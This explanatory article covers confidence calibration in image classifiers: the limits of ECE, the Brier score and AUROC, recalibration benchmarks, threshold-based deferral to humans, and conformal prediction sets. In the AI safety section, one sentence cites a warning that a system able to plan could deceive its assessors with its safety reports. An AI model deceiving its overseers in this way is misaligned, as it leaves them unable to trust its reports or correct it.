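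If the test set mixes known and unknown images, the calibration error depends heavily on the proportion of each. Suppose a classifier gives every image 90% confidence and is right on 90% of the known images and none of the unknown ones. If 1% of the images are unknown, its accuracy is 89.1%, so it is overconfident by less than a point. If half are unknown, as in the outlier exposure tests, it is overconfident by 45 points. Lowering every confidence to 45% would make it perfectly calibrated on that mixture, but it would still give unknown images the same confidence as known ones.

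For this reason, researchers usually check whether confidence is lower on unknown images than on known ones. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O for this test, along with ImageNet-A. ImageNet-O has 2,000 images from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen because a ResNet-50 gave them high confidence. The test mixes these with ordinary images from 200 ImageNet classes and flags the images with the lowest confidence as unknown. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unknown, and recall is the share of unknown images that are flagged. Varying the confidence threshold traces a curve of precision against recall, and the score is the area under that curve.

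Random flagging would score about 16.7%, because one image in six is unknown, and perfect separation would score 100%. A ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, so its confidence was useless for this purpose. This is unsurprising given how the researchers chose the images, but a ResNet-152 reached only 18.0%, and a Vision Transformer, which has a very different design, reached 24.8%.

Ovadia and colleagues used measures that need no labels for the unknown images. They plotted how often each confidence occurred and the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. Most methods made confident predictions when a network trained on handwritten digits received letters from the notMNIST dataset.

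They also mixed known and unknown inputs and calculated the accuracy of the predictions above each confidence threshold. In one test, on DNA from 10 known and 60 unknown classes of bacteria, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

When networks trained on CIFAR-10 received photographs of house numbers, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy of all the methods. However, a temperature above 1 also lowers confidence on familiar images, so high entropy on unfamiliar images does not guarantee that a threshold can separate the two.

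## What a low calibration error does not show

A classifier with an RMS calibration error of zero can still have useless confidences. This is true even if the error is known exactly for the images the classifier will be used on, with no noise from small bins, no errors cancelling inside wide bins and no distribution shift.

### A confidence that never changes

The classifier in the earlier example labelled 827 of 1,000 images correctly, with confidences of 0.99, 0.80 and 0.55, and had an RMS calibration error of 8.5 points. Replacing all three confidences with 0.827 reduces the error to zero, because 82.7% of the labels are correct. But every image then has the same confidence, so the confidence cannot be used to choose which labels to check.

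A classifier can have zero calibration error if it reports the same confidence for every image, equal to its overall accuracy on the test set, like a forecaster who announces the same chance of rain every morning. The problem is harder to notice in the classifier because it still chooses its labels as well as before, so its accuracy does not fall.

The problem is visible in the refinement part of the Brier score, which rises from 0.103 to 0.143, the highest value possible at this accuracy. The Brier score therefore gets worse, from 0.110 to 0.143, even though the miscalibration is gone.

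The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures separation directly. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correctly labelled image has higher confidence than a randomly chosen mislabelled one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. In the example, there are 827 × 173 = 143,071 such pairs of images. The original confidences give an AUROC of 84%, and the constant confidence gives 50% because every pair is tied.

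AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though no patient's estimated risk would then exceed 1%. On 894 women, the real model had an AUROC of 0.91, which is the chance that a malignant tumour gets a higher probability than a benign one. Yet there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

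Recalibration usually improves calibration but has little effect on discrimination, which AUROC measures. In six tests on medical images, *CRS-Bench* (2026) found that recalibration cut the ECE by 54 to 77% but raised AUROC by only about 0.001. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) simulates two models whose confidences differ by a constant, and finds that they have different ECEs but identical AUROCs.

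With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change the AUROC, because it keeps the confidences in the same order. With more classes, it can change the order of a few images. For example, an image with logits of 2, 0 and −20 has a higher confidence than one with logits of 2.5, 0 and 0 at a temperature of 1 (88% against 86%), but a slightly lower confidence at a temperature of 0.5.

Some calibration methods make confidence worse at separating correct labels from wrong ones. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) found that popular methods improved calibration but generally made wrong labels harder to pick out, including on ImageNet. Someone who accepted only the most confident labels would have accepted more mistakes than with the ordinary network. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports the same harm from calibration methods and also from methods for detecting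 unfamiliar images. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) counters that a suitable calibration method can help in certain tasks. Both can be true, and comparing the AUROC before and after calibration takes little computation.

### Groups that cancel out

Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.80 to each of 1,000 street photographs, half taken by day and half at night. It labels 95% of the daytime photographs and 65% of the night photographs correctly. That makes 800 correct labels in total, so the calibration error is zero. But the classifier makes 175 mistakes on the night photographs, where its confidence implies 100.

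If the classifier had reported 0.95 by day and 0.65 at night, its Brier score would have been 0.1375 instead of 0.16. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the 15-point gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. This difference is part of the refinement because the classifier gave both groups the same confidence. Van Calster and colleagues note that machine learning researchers call this hidden part "grouping loss".

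The dirty lens in the previous section did its damage in this way, by changing the mix of two such groups.

Averages can hide differences between groups of cases. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) used hospital notes written before each X-ray to estimate how likely each finding was. For oedema (a build-up of fluid), the X-ray model's AUROC was 0.90 in the quarter of cases with the lowest prior risk and 0.81 in the quarter with the highest. The model was therefore less able to separate patients with oedema from those without it when doctors already had reason to suspect it. AUROC measures this separation rather than calibration, but a single overall calibration figure can hide differences between groups in the same way.

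Multicalibration is the stricter requirement that a classifier be calibrated in many groups at once:

$$P(\text{label correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c,\ \text{image in group } G) = c$$

for every confidence c and every group G on a list. The groups may overlap, so one photograph can count as "night", "rain" and "old camera". According to *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022), the idea began in research on fairness, as a protection against predictions that are right on average for a population but wrong for people in some part of it.

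To check calibration within groups in practice, *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) takes a fixed list of groups from the dataset's metadata, computes a binned calibration error inside each and reports the worst. Dividing by the size of the group keeps a large error in a small group from being hidden by the rest of the data. If 1% of images have a gap of 30 points between confidence and accuracy, they add only 0.3 points to the overall ECE.

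The largest gap between confidence and accuracy across many groups is also noisy. In a group of 200 images at 80% confidence, chance typically moves the accuracy by 2.8 points. Across 20 separate groups of that size, even a perfectly calibrated classifier will usually have a largest gap of around 6 points. An alarming result for one small group is a reason to collect more images of that kind before drawing conclusions.

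*Low-Degree Multicalibration* also points out that full multicalibration needs too many samples and too much computation to be practical with more than a few classes. Someone also has to list the groups, and *Clustered Calibration* (2025) warns that multicalibration can miss any group left off the list. It proposes looking for further groups in how the trained model arranges the data, which may find some of the missing ones.

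### The classes the classifier did not choose

The RMS error tests only the probability of the chosen label. Kumar and colleagues describe a diagnosis system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of something else. Suppose that 1,000 scans receive exactly these outputs, and that the patients turn out as follows:

| Class | Output | Share of patients | Gap |
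|---|---|---|---|
| Benign tumour (chosen label) | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Aggressive cancer | 10% | 30% | +20 points |
| Other conditions | 40% | 20% | −20 points |

The chosen label is right half the time, which matches its confidence, so the calibration error is zero. But a doctor who relied on the outputs would expect 100 of these patients to have an aggressive cancer, when 300 do.

Class-by-class calibration rules this out. It requires that, for every class k and every value q,

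$$P(\text{true class} = k \mid p_k = q) = q$$

where p_k is the classifier's output for class k. Kumar and colleagues measure departures from it by averaging the squared gaps over the classes and taking the root, and they let the user give important classes more weight. With equal weights, the example has an error of 16 points. With 80% of the weight on the cancer and 10% on each of the others, it has 19. (Nixon and colleagues' ACE tests much the same thing.)

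Full calibration is stricter still, because it conditions on the entire list of outputs:

$$P(\text{true class} = k \mid \text{outputs} = (v_1, \dots, v_K)) = v_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

A classifier can be calibrated for each class separately even when every full list of probabilities it gives is wrong. Suppose that it always gives its three classes 60%, 30% and 10%, in each of the six possible orders equally often. When the order is dog–cat–horse, cat–horse–dog or horse–dog–cat, the first choice is right 70% of the time, the second 20% and the third 10%. For the other three orders, the figures are 50%, 40% and 10%. Each class receives 60% in one order from each group, so it is correct in 60% of those cases on average. Similarly, each class is correct in 30% of the cases where it receives 30%, and in 10% of the cases where it receives 10%.

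Testing full calibration is impractical for most image classifiers. With outputs rounded to the nearest 10%, a three-class classifier has 66 possible lists of class probabilities and a ten-class one has 92,378, about nine for every image in CIFAR-10's test set. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error* (Bairaktari and Nguyen, 2025) cites a proof that, for one natural definition, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of classes. The paper proposes a weaker error measure that needs far fewer samples because it gives rare lists very little influence.

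A low calibration error on the chosen label is weak evidence that the probabilities for the other classes are well calibrated. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, prove that for a broad family of measures, including the squared error, the chosen-label error is a lower bound on the error across all classes. The better recalibration method can also depend on which error is measured. Kumar and colleagues cite two studies in which temperature scaling had a lower error than vector scaling on the chosen label but a higher error when each class was measured separately. Vector scaling fits a separate multiplier and shift for every class, so it can correct a single class whose probabilities are consistently too low.

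### Wrong and disputed labels

Calibration error is measured by comparing confidence with image labels, and people make mistakes when they label images. Suppose that a classifier is right on 99% of the images to which it gives 99% confidence, but 5% of the test labels are wrong at random. It will agree with only about 94% of the labels and look overconfident by five points. Recalibrating it on similar labels would lower its confidence to 94% and its measured error to zero, but the classifier, which was calibrated before, would now be underconfident by five points.

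Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, analyse this for two-class problems. Let a be the chance that an annotator (a person who labels the data) calls a negative case positive, and b the chance that the annotator calls a positive case positive. If the true share of positives at some confidence is m, the annotator will report

$$a + (b - a)\,m$$

With a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and m = 0.8, this comes to 0.74, so a calibrated prediction of 80% seems six points too high. Using more images doesn't remove this bias, because it only makes the estimate of 0.74 more precise. A majority vote among several annotators does not in general remove it either.

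If a and b are known, replacing each label A, coded as 1 or 0, with (A − a)/(b − a) corrects the average. In the example, a positive label becomes 1.125 and a negative one −0.125. The average over 74% positives and 26% negatives is 0.80, the true share of positives.

The values of a and b are usually unknown, but how often annotators agree on the same images gives some information about them. Hanada and Futami show that three informative annotators can be enough, or two if the images also fall into a low-scoring and a high-scoring group with different shares of positives. In experiments on partly simulated data, their corrected ECE closely tracked the ECE computed from clean labels.

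The method assumes that, for a given true class, annotators err independently of one another and at the same rate whatever the classifier's score. These are strong assumptions for images. A blurred scan is hard for every doctor who reads it and probably for the classifier too, so their mistakes will tend to fall on the same cases.

Experts also disagree about some images. If seven of ten specialists call a lesion malignant, a confidence of 70% matches their opinions exactly but may be far from what a biopsy would show. Some researchers model the spread of expert opinion, while Hanada and Futami aim at the single underlying truth. In their tests with human annotations, the choice of reference labels could reverse the conclusion about whether recalibration had helped.

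### Lowering the error without better predictions

Chidambaram and Ge tested the constant-confidence method on a Vision Transformer for ImageNet. They measured the model's accuracy on 10,000 images, used that accuracy as its confidence on each of the 40,000 test images, and divided the remaining probability evenly among the other 999 classes. The table compares the result with two ordinary recalibration methods on the same test images. The Brier score is calculated over all the classes.

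| Recalibration | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 9.4% | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 2.6% | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 5.1% | 0.272 |
| Constant confidence | 85.1% | 0.2% | 0.275 |

If a paper reported only accuracy and ECE, the constant would look like the best method by far. Chidambaram and Ge complain that many influential papers focus on those two numbers, including the main text of Guo and colleagues. They don't dispute these papers' findings. Nobody would publish a constant confidence as an advance, but a more sophisticated method could lower its ECE partly in the same way.

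The largest comparison of recalibration methods so far suggests that this worry is justified. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, collected the predictions of trained classifiers in nearly 2,000 experiments, each of which pairs one classifier with one dataset. They fitted about 20 recalibration methods to held-out predictions and scored the results on test data. Most of the data are tables. Only 41 experiments involve images:

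- 13 have two classes, and use breast ultrasound scans, chest X-rays, and CIFAR-10 regrouped into animals and machines.
- 20 have more classes, and use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, birds, skin lesions and retinal scans.
- 8 use ImageNet.

The four researchers ranked the methods by how often each beat the others on the Brier score. On two-class images, Platt scaling applied to the logits ranked first. With more classes, structured matrix scaling beat about 95% of the other methods. It computes each class's new score from the old scores of all the classes, with penalties that keep the many fitted weights small. The researchers invented this method themselves, but they have published the data and code. ImageNet has too many classes for it, and ensemble temperature scaling ranked first there. That method mixes the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities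 for all classes.

Histogram binning, which works one class at a time and replaces each output with the observed frequency in its bin, gave very different results. The table shows average improvements multiplied by 100, so a negative number means that recalibration made things worse.

| Method | Brier, 20 multiclass | ECE | Accuracy | Brier, ImageNet | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
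| Structured matrix scaling | 5.2 | 8.9 | 0.8 | – | – | – |
| Temperature scaling | 4.1 | 8.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Binning, equal width | 0.3 | 5.1 | −0.6 | −11.0 | −2.9 | −6.0 |
| Binning, equal count | −5.1 | 6.7 | −10.9 | −65.1 | 2.8 | −73.7 |

On ImageNet, equal-count binning destroyed the classifiers. They lost 74 points of accuracy, and their ECE improved.

The binning probably explains this result. The benchmark used ten bins per class, so the top bin for "goldfish" holds a tenth of all images. Only one image in a thousand shows a goldfish, so at most 1% of the images in that bin can be goldfish, and the class can never receive a probability above 1%. An average image lands in the top bin of 100 classes, which all get about the same tiny probability, so the classifier chooses among them almost at random. Its predictions are usually wrong, but the ECE is low because its confidence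 is also low.

The harm was smaller or absent elsewhere. The loss of 5.1 on the multiclass images has a margin of error of 6.7, so it could be due to chance. On two-class images, equal-count binning improved both the ECE and the Brier score, though less than Platt scaling did. A related method that averages over many ways of binning had the largest ECE improvement of any method on those images but ranked 17th of 20 on the Brier score. These results are not evidence against using adaptive bins to measure calibration error, because measuring it doesn't change the classifier's outputs.

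### The case for ranking by Brier improvement

Berta and colleagues argue that researchers should compare recalibration methods by how much each one lowers the Brier score of the same frozen classifier on the same test set. The argument rests on the split of that score into calibration error and refinement:

1. Recalibration sees only the classifier's outputs, not the images. It cannot separate images that had identical outputs, so it cannot lower the refinement.
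2. It can raise the refinement, by giving the same output to images that used to have different ones.
3. Any fall in the Brier score must therefore come from better calibration, and any loss of separation counts against the method.

The comparison also uses no bins or estimates of the true accuracy at each confidence, so it avoids the estimation problems described in the earlier sections. In the example with 1,000 images, correcting each of the three confidences separately improves the Brier score by 0.007, while using the constant 0.827 for every image worsens it by 0.033.

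This argument is hard to fault for its purpose, but it has a side effect in CalArena. The Brier score covers all the classes there, so it rewards full calibration. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking might change if only the chosen label matters. They also ran every method with fixed settings and call their image benchmarks small.

### What the Brier score cannot answer

A hospital that is considering buying a classifier wants to know instead whether predictions made with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time, and the Brier score does not measure this. A classifier that always reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time has a Brier score of 0.160. One that always reports 99% and is right 90% of the time has a score of 0.098, which is better because lower is better, even though it makes ten times as many mistakes as its confidence implies.

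Task difficulty affects the Brier score much more than moderate miscalibration does. Hoessly calculates that if the true probability of an event rises from 10% to 20% and the forecasts stay perfect, the expected score worsens by 0.07, seven times as much as it does when forecasts are ten percentage points off. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) concludes that the Brier score allows only a relative assessment of calibration, and Van Calster and colleagues find that its values have no intuitive meaning.

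CalArena does not really contradict this. It describes estimating calibration error as an open challenge in general, and claims only that repairs can be ranked without such an estimate.

For medical models, Van Calster and colleagues recommend a reliability diagram with confidence intervals rather than a summary number. They also recommend reporting the AUROC, a plot of the distribution of predicted probabilities and a measure of clinical usefulness. A constant-confidence classifier would be easy to spot in such a report, because its reliability diagram would be a single point on the diagonal and its AUROC would be 50%.

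## How confidence is used in safety decisions

Safety systems usually act on a classifier's label only if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise they defer, by passing the image to a person or relying on another sensor. The right threshold depends on how likely a mistake is, and the confidence is often the system's only estimate of this likelihood.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose that deferring an image costs d and acting on a wrong label costs L, in money, time or any other unit, while acting on a right label costs nothing. If the label is right with probability p, acting on it costs (1 − p)L on average. This is no more than d when

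$$p \ge 1 - \frac{d}{L}$$

The right side is the confidence threshold for acting on a label. If a mistake is 50 times as bad as a deferral, the system should act only on labels with at least 98% confidence. If a mistake is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 99.9%.

This assumes that the doctor who receives the image never makes a mistake. If the doctor mislabels a share e of these images, the expected loss from deferring is d + eL and the threshold falls to 1 − d/L − e. With L = 50, d = 1 and a doctor who is wrong 3% of the time, the threshold is 0.95 instead of 0.98.

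Mistakes can also differ in severity. In cancer screening, calling an abnormal cell normal is usually much worse than the reverse, so each label can have its own threshold. If a wrong "normal" is 500 times as bad as a deferral and a wrong "abnormal" is 20 times as bad, the system needs 99.8% confidence to act on "normal" but only 95% to act on "abnormal".

### How much miscalibration can cost

The system does not know the true accuracy at each confidence level, so it compares the confidence with the threshold instead. Let t be the threshold, c the confidence and p_c the accuracy at that confidence. Since d = L(1 − t), acting on these labels instead of deferring changes the average cost by

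$$L(1-p_c) - L(1-t) = L(t-p_c)$$

A limit on the cost of miscalibration follows in four steps:

1. If c and p_c are on the same side of t, the confidence leads to the right decision and there is no extra cost.
2. If they are on opposite sides, the decision is wrong and costs L|t − p_c| more than the right one.
3. In that case t lies between c and p_c, so |t − p_c| is at most |c − p_c|, the size of the calibration gap.
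4. The extra cost at each confidence level is therefore at most L times the size of the gap.

Averaging over all predictions gives

$$\text{average extra cost} \le L \times \text{ECE} \le L \times \text{RMS calibration error}$$

The second inequality holds because the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, prove the ECE bound for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to cancel a flight, with costs scaled so that L = 1. In one example that nearly reaches the bound, an event happens 75% of the time, and the forecast is slightly below 75% whenever the event is going to happen and slightly above whenever it is not. Every decision made with a 75% threshold is then wrong. The extra cost is 0.375, and the ECE is only slightly higher. Measures that change little when the confidences change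 little, such as the smooth ECE, are close to zero in this example, so they cannot give the same guarantee.

### The gap near the threshold

In the example with 1,000 images, suppose L = 50 and d = 1, so the threshold is 0.98. The system acts on the 600 labels with 0.99 confidence, but only 97% are right. The 18 mistakes produce a loss of 900, while deferring these images would have produced a loss of 600. The extra loss is 300, or 0.3 per image over the whole test set. The system defers the other 400 images, which is the right decision despite their much larger calibration gaps.

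All the extra cost therefore comes from the group with the highest confidence, which supplies only 3% of the squared RMS error. Correcting that group's confidence would remove the extra cost but reduce the RMS error only from 8.5 points to 8.4. Correcting the two lower confidences instead would reduce the RMS error to 1.5 points but would not change any decisions.

The result depends on where the threshold falls:

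| Cost of a mistake (d = 1) | Threshold | Group wrongly accepted | Extra cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.95 | None | 0 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.995 | None | 0 |

The bound holds in every row but is not very informative. For L = 50, it allows an extra loss of 3.1 per image using the ECE and 4.3 using the RMS error, although deferring every image would give a loss of only 1 per image. To guarantee an extra loss below 0.1, the ECE would have to be below 0.002, which is lower than the ECE that chance alone produces on many test sets. When mistakes cause very large losses, a low overall calibration error is weak evidence that the decisions are good.

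A more useful check is to count the mistakes among the labels the system would act on. Compared with deferring everything, acting on them raises the average cost by

$$L \times (\text{share of images accepted}) \times (t - \text{accuracy on those images})$$

In the example this is 50 × 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.3. The calculation needs no bins, but it needs enough images. At a threshold of 0.98, it takes about 149 accepted labels in a row without a mistake to be 95% sure that the error rate is below 2%. At 0.999, it takes about 3,000 to be equally sure that the rate is below 0.1%. The average can also look acceptable when the system should have deferred a group of images just above the threshold, so it helps to check that range separately.

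Rossellini and colleagues propose the cutoff calibration error, a measure designed for such decisions. To compute it, they sum outcome minus confidence over the predictions in an interval of confidences and divide by the total number of predictions. The error is the largest absolute value of this result over all possible intervals. Unlike the ECE, it can be estimated reliably without assumptions about how accuracy changes with confidence.

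Cutoff calibration error also limits the loss from decisions. The loss exceeds that of the best rule that acts on high confidences and defers low ones by at most 2L times the cutoff calibration error. This comparison is reasonable because hardly anyone would act at 98% confidence and defer at 99%. The paper also proves a limit on this error after isotonic regression, a recalibration method that fits a non-decreasing step function. For Platt scaling, it gives an example in which the error stays large however much data there is.

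### Risk-coverage curves

Hospitals rarely know L and d exactly, so it helps to see what different thresholds would do. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the accepted labels (the selective risk) against the share of images accepted (the coverage). The 1,000-image example gives three points:

| Labels accepted | Coverage | Mistakes accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.99 | 60% | 18 | 3.0% |
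| Confidence 0.80 or more | 90% | 108 | 12.0% |
| All | 100% | 173 | 17.3% |

A hospital that can tolerate a 3% error rate would accept 60% of the labels and have doctors check the rest.

Like the AUROC, the curve does not reveal overconfidence. Someone with enough labelled images can choose a threshold from the curve without interpreting confidence as a probability. Calibration is still convenient because, when the costs change, the formula gives the new threshold without rechecking labelled data.

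Accepting only confident predictions can reduce errors considerably. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv reached a 2% top-5 error on ImageNet in 2017 by accepting predictions for 60% of the images. A top-5 error means the correct class is not among the five most probable ones, so the error for the first choice would be higher. The same paper cites later work showing the accepted predictions can still be poorly calibrated.

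Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AURC, where lower is better. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object that this area gives too much weight to mistakes made with high confidence. The most confident mistake counts at almost every point on the curve, and it raises the error rate most at low coverage, where few images are accepted. In a test set of 1,000 images, a mistake on the most confident prediction adds about 11 times as much to the area as a mistake in the middle of the ranking.

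They instead divide the number of accepted mistakes by the number of all images, which gives the risk that an image leads to an undetected mistake. In the table above, this generalized risk is 1.8%, 10.8% and 17.3%. In the area under the new curve, the most confident mistake counts only twice as much as one in the middle of the confidence order. The change considerably altered the ranking of confidence methods on five of their six datasets.

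A heavy penalty on confident mistakes is not obviously a flaw for safety purposes, because nobody checks those predictions. But a hospital uses one confidence threshold at a time and can read the error rate at that threshold directly. The area measures are mainly useful to researchers who do not know which threshold people will choose.

### Deferral in medicine and robotics

In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) simulated deferral on 917 images of single cervical cells, 675 of them abnormal. They trained two small transformers, applied temperature scaling to each and combined them in an ensemble. They split the images into five parts and tested on each part in turn, using transformers trained on the other four. The table compares the better single transformer with the ensemble.

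| Measure | Single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Abnormal cells labelled normal | 10 | 14 |
| AURC | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Coverage before the first mistake | 18.3% | 72.8% |

The two classifiers did not differ significantly in accuracy. The ensemble had the higher ECE and missed more abnormal cells, but it was better at giving its mistakes low confidence rankings. Choosing the classifier with the lower ECE would therefore have meant choosing the worse one for deferral. With the ideal threshold, a specialist would have had to check only 249 of the 917 images to catch all of the ensemble's mistakes.

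The difference in AURC is fairly convincing because the ensemble did better on all five parts. The coverage figures are much less stable because each depends on a single image, the most confident mistake. Nobody could have known the ideal threshold in advance, and even 668 correct labels in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.4%. The difference in ECE is less than a percentage point and could easily be noise with so few images.

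The results also may not carry over to real screening. Most of these cells are abnormal, while most screening slides are negative, so the accuracy of each label would change. No specialist took part, so the study does not measure how well people would handle the deferred cells.

Calibration can prevent harm even if the confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. In the medical tests by Byun and colleagues, the overconfident Qwen3-VL-32B was right only 65% of the time. If a wrong answer carries a loss of L = 50 and sending a question to a doctor carries a loss of d = 1, acting on all the model's answers would give an average loss of about 17 per question, compared with 1 for sending them all to a doctor. Recalibration would probably leave few answers above a threshold of 0.98, so the doctor would see nearly all the questions, and the model would do little harm but save little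 work.

To save work, the system needs to be better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. For Qwen3-VL-8B on open-ended questions, with confidence measured by repeated answers, adding a signal for whether the answer depended on the image raised the AUROC from 64% to 75%. At 75%, many wrong answers would still rank above right ones.

In robotics, the system has to decide whether to start or continue a task. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied four models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each movement has several parts, such as turning the wrist or closing the gripper, and the model assigns a probability to its choice for each part. They averaged these probabilities, usually before the first movement, and compared the average with how often the robot completed the task.

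The models learned to predict the next movement, so this average may not reflect the chance of success. Two simple changes improved its calibration. Rewording the instruction several times ("grab the mug" for "pick up the coffee cup") and averaging the resulting confidences consistently lowered the calibration error. Recalibrating each part of the movement separately also helped, because confidence was too high for some parts and too low for others. All the tests were in simulation, and they measured calibration rather than whether handing tasks to a person prevents accidents.

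### The argument from AI safety

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) argues that the people who oversee an AI system need to know when to trust it and when to override it. If they cannot tell, they may defer to the system too often and give up too much control. Calibrated probabilities would help them see which inputs the system can handle. The paper considers calibration harder on unfamiliar data than on ordinary test sets. This is consistent with later studies, which measured a loss of calibration on changed images.

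*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) applies the argument to more advanced systems. A report of low confidence could trigger more human oversight, direct limited human attention to where it is most useful, or help a system recognize that it needs repair or should be shut down. But the paper warns that calibrated safety reports may be harder to get from a system that can plan to deceive its assessors. That worry does not apply to an ordinary image classifier, which only maps pixels to probabilities.

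In *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2024), Rudner and Toner describe the aim as systems that "know what they don't know". Their example is a car that sounds an alarm in a situation it cannot handle. For a car trained on the roads of San Francisco, a Boston winter would be such a situation, because the training data would contain no snow.

An ordinary classifier labels every image, even one that is ambiguous, resembles training images with unreliable labels, comes from a region with little training data, or belongs to a class that was missing from training. Confidence alone may not reveal all these situations. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that every classifier should have a separate model of its own competence, which decides whether to accept or reject each image.

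Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, recommends detectors that flag unusual inputs for human review or switch the system to a cautious fallback. They should catch most real problems but raise few false alarms, because people who get too many stop paying attention. The threshold rule can easily produce too many false alarms. With a threshold of 0.98, a calibrated classifier sends labels with 97% confidence to a person for review, and about 97 out of 100 of those labels are right. If the reviewer gets bored and misses mistakes, deferring becomes less valuable and the threshold formula no longer holds.

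Calibration is not usually the top priority, even within AI safety. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives "interpretable uncertainty" two dots out of three for importance, while nine of the twelve problems it lists get three. It also rates the topic as one of the least neglected. The paper calls these ratings rough, but they seem reasonable, since a reliable confidence estimate helps only if someone can act on it in time.

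### Rare mistakes with high confidence

A deferral rule cannot catch a mistake made with 99% confidence. Calibration limits how often such mistakes happen on average, but they may be concentrated in one kind of image. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, demonstrated this with a classifier for cats and dogs. They removed black cats from the training images, so the remaining cats tended to be light, and then applied temperature scaling. A reliability diagram for the images labelled "cat" still showed very little overconfidence.

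The researchers looked for hidden mistakes by altering each image until its label changed. They then checked the images whose labels changed after unusually small alterations, given their level of confidence. The first 20 images they checked contained, on average, four times as many mistakes as the confidences implied. For example, 20 labels at 90% confidence should include two mistakes, and at this rate the search would find eight. Checking images at random found mistakes at almost exactly the rate the confidences implied. Many of the mistakes were on images of dogs with light fur or on a light background.

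This is the problem of groups that cancel out, but the method found it without a list of groups. Its advantage shrank with more checks, to just over twice the implied rate after 50 images. The researchers planted the weakness, so the experiment does not show how common such weaknesses are. But the method needs very few labels and no access to the classifier's internals, so a hospital could run a similar search before relying on a high threshold.

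### Deliberately altered images

The cost bound applies to the average over the images a system normally receives, so it does not protect against someone who chooses the images. Small changes to the pixels, often invisible to people, can make a neural network give the wrong label with high confidence, and the altered image then passes the threshold. A low calibration error on ordinary photographs is no evidence against this, because the test set contains no altered images.

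Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2021 that defences were struggling to keep up with attacks. They also pointed out that an attacker can alter an image visibly if nobody is looking at it. They suggested defences such as comparing images from several cameras, since an altered image may not match the others, and training systems to give unusual altered images low confidence. If somebody has a reason to fool a system, such as one that detects intruders, it would be unwise to skip every other check because the system's confidence is high.

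### How people use the number

When a system defers to a person or displays its confidence next to a label, the result depends on how people respond. A doctor who sees "95%" may skip another test that would have revealed a mistake. CSET's *Key Takeaways for "Key Concepts in AI Safety"*, a summary of Rudner and Toner's paper, says that good estimates of uncertainty can reduce overreliance on AI. The paper itself says that these estimates can also create a false sense of confidence, because a system may be very confident about an input unlike its training data.

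People plausibly check a prediction more closely when the displayed confidence is low and less closely when it is high, but neither document establishes which effect is larger. Rudner and Toner therefore consider display design and user training important. Users need to know what the number means and when it is likely to be wrong. With good calibration, predictions shown at 95% confidence are wrong about one time in twenty on average, but calibration cannot ensure that a tired doctor keeps that error rate in mind.

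### Prediction sets

One reply to these problems is to give people a set of possible labels instead of one label and a number. Conformal prediction builds such sets with a guarantee that they contain the correct label at a chosen rate, say 90%. A common version has four steps:

1. Take labelled images that the classifier has not trained on, for example 99 of them.
2. For each, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct class.
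3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new image, include every class whose score is at most 0.85, which means every class with a probability of at least 0.15.

The photograph with 80% for dog, 13% for cat and 7% for horse gets the set "dog". One with 50% for dog, 40% for cat and 10% for horse gets "dog or cat". The system can act when the set has one label, or when all the labels in it require the same action, and defer otherwise.

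If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. The score is therefore among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time, and whenever it is, the set contains the correct label. This guarantee holds even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated, though the sets may then be larger than necessary.

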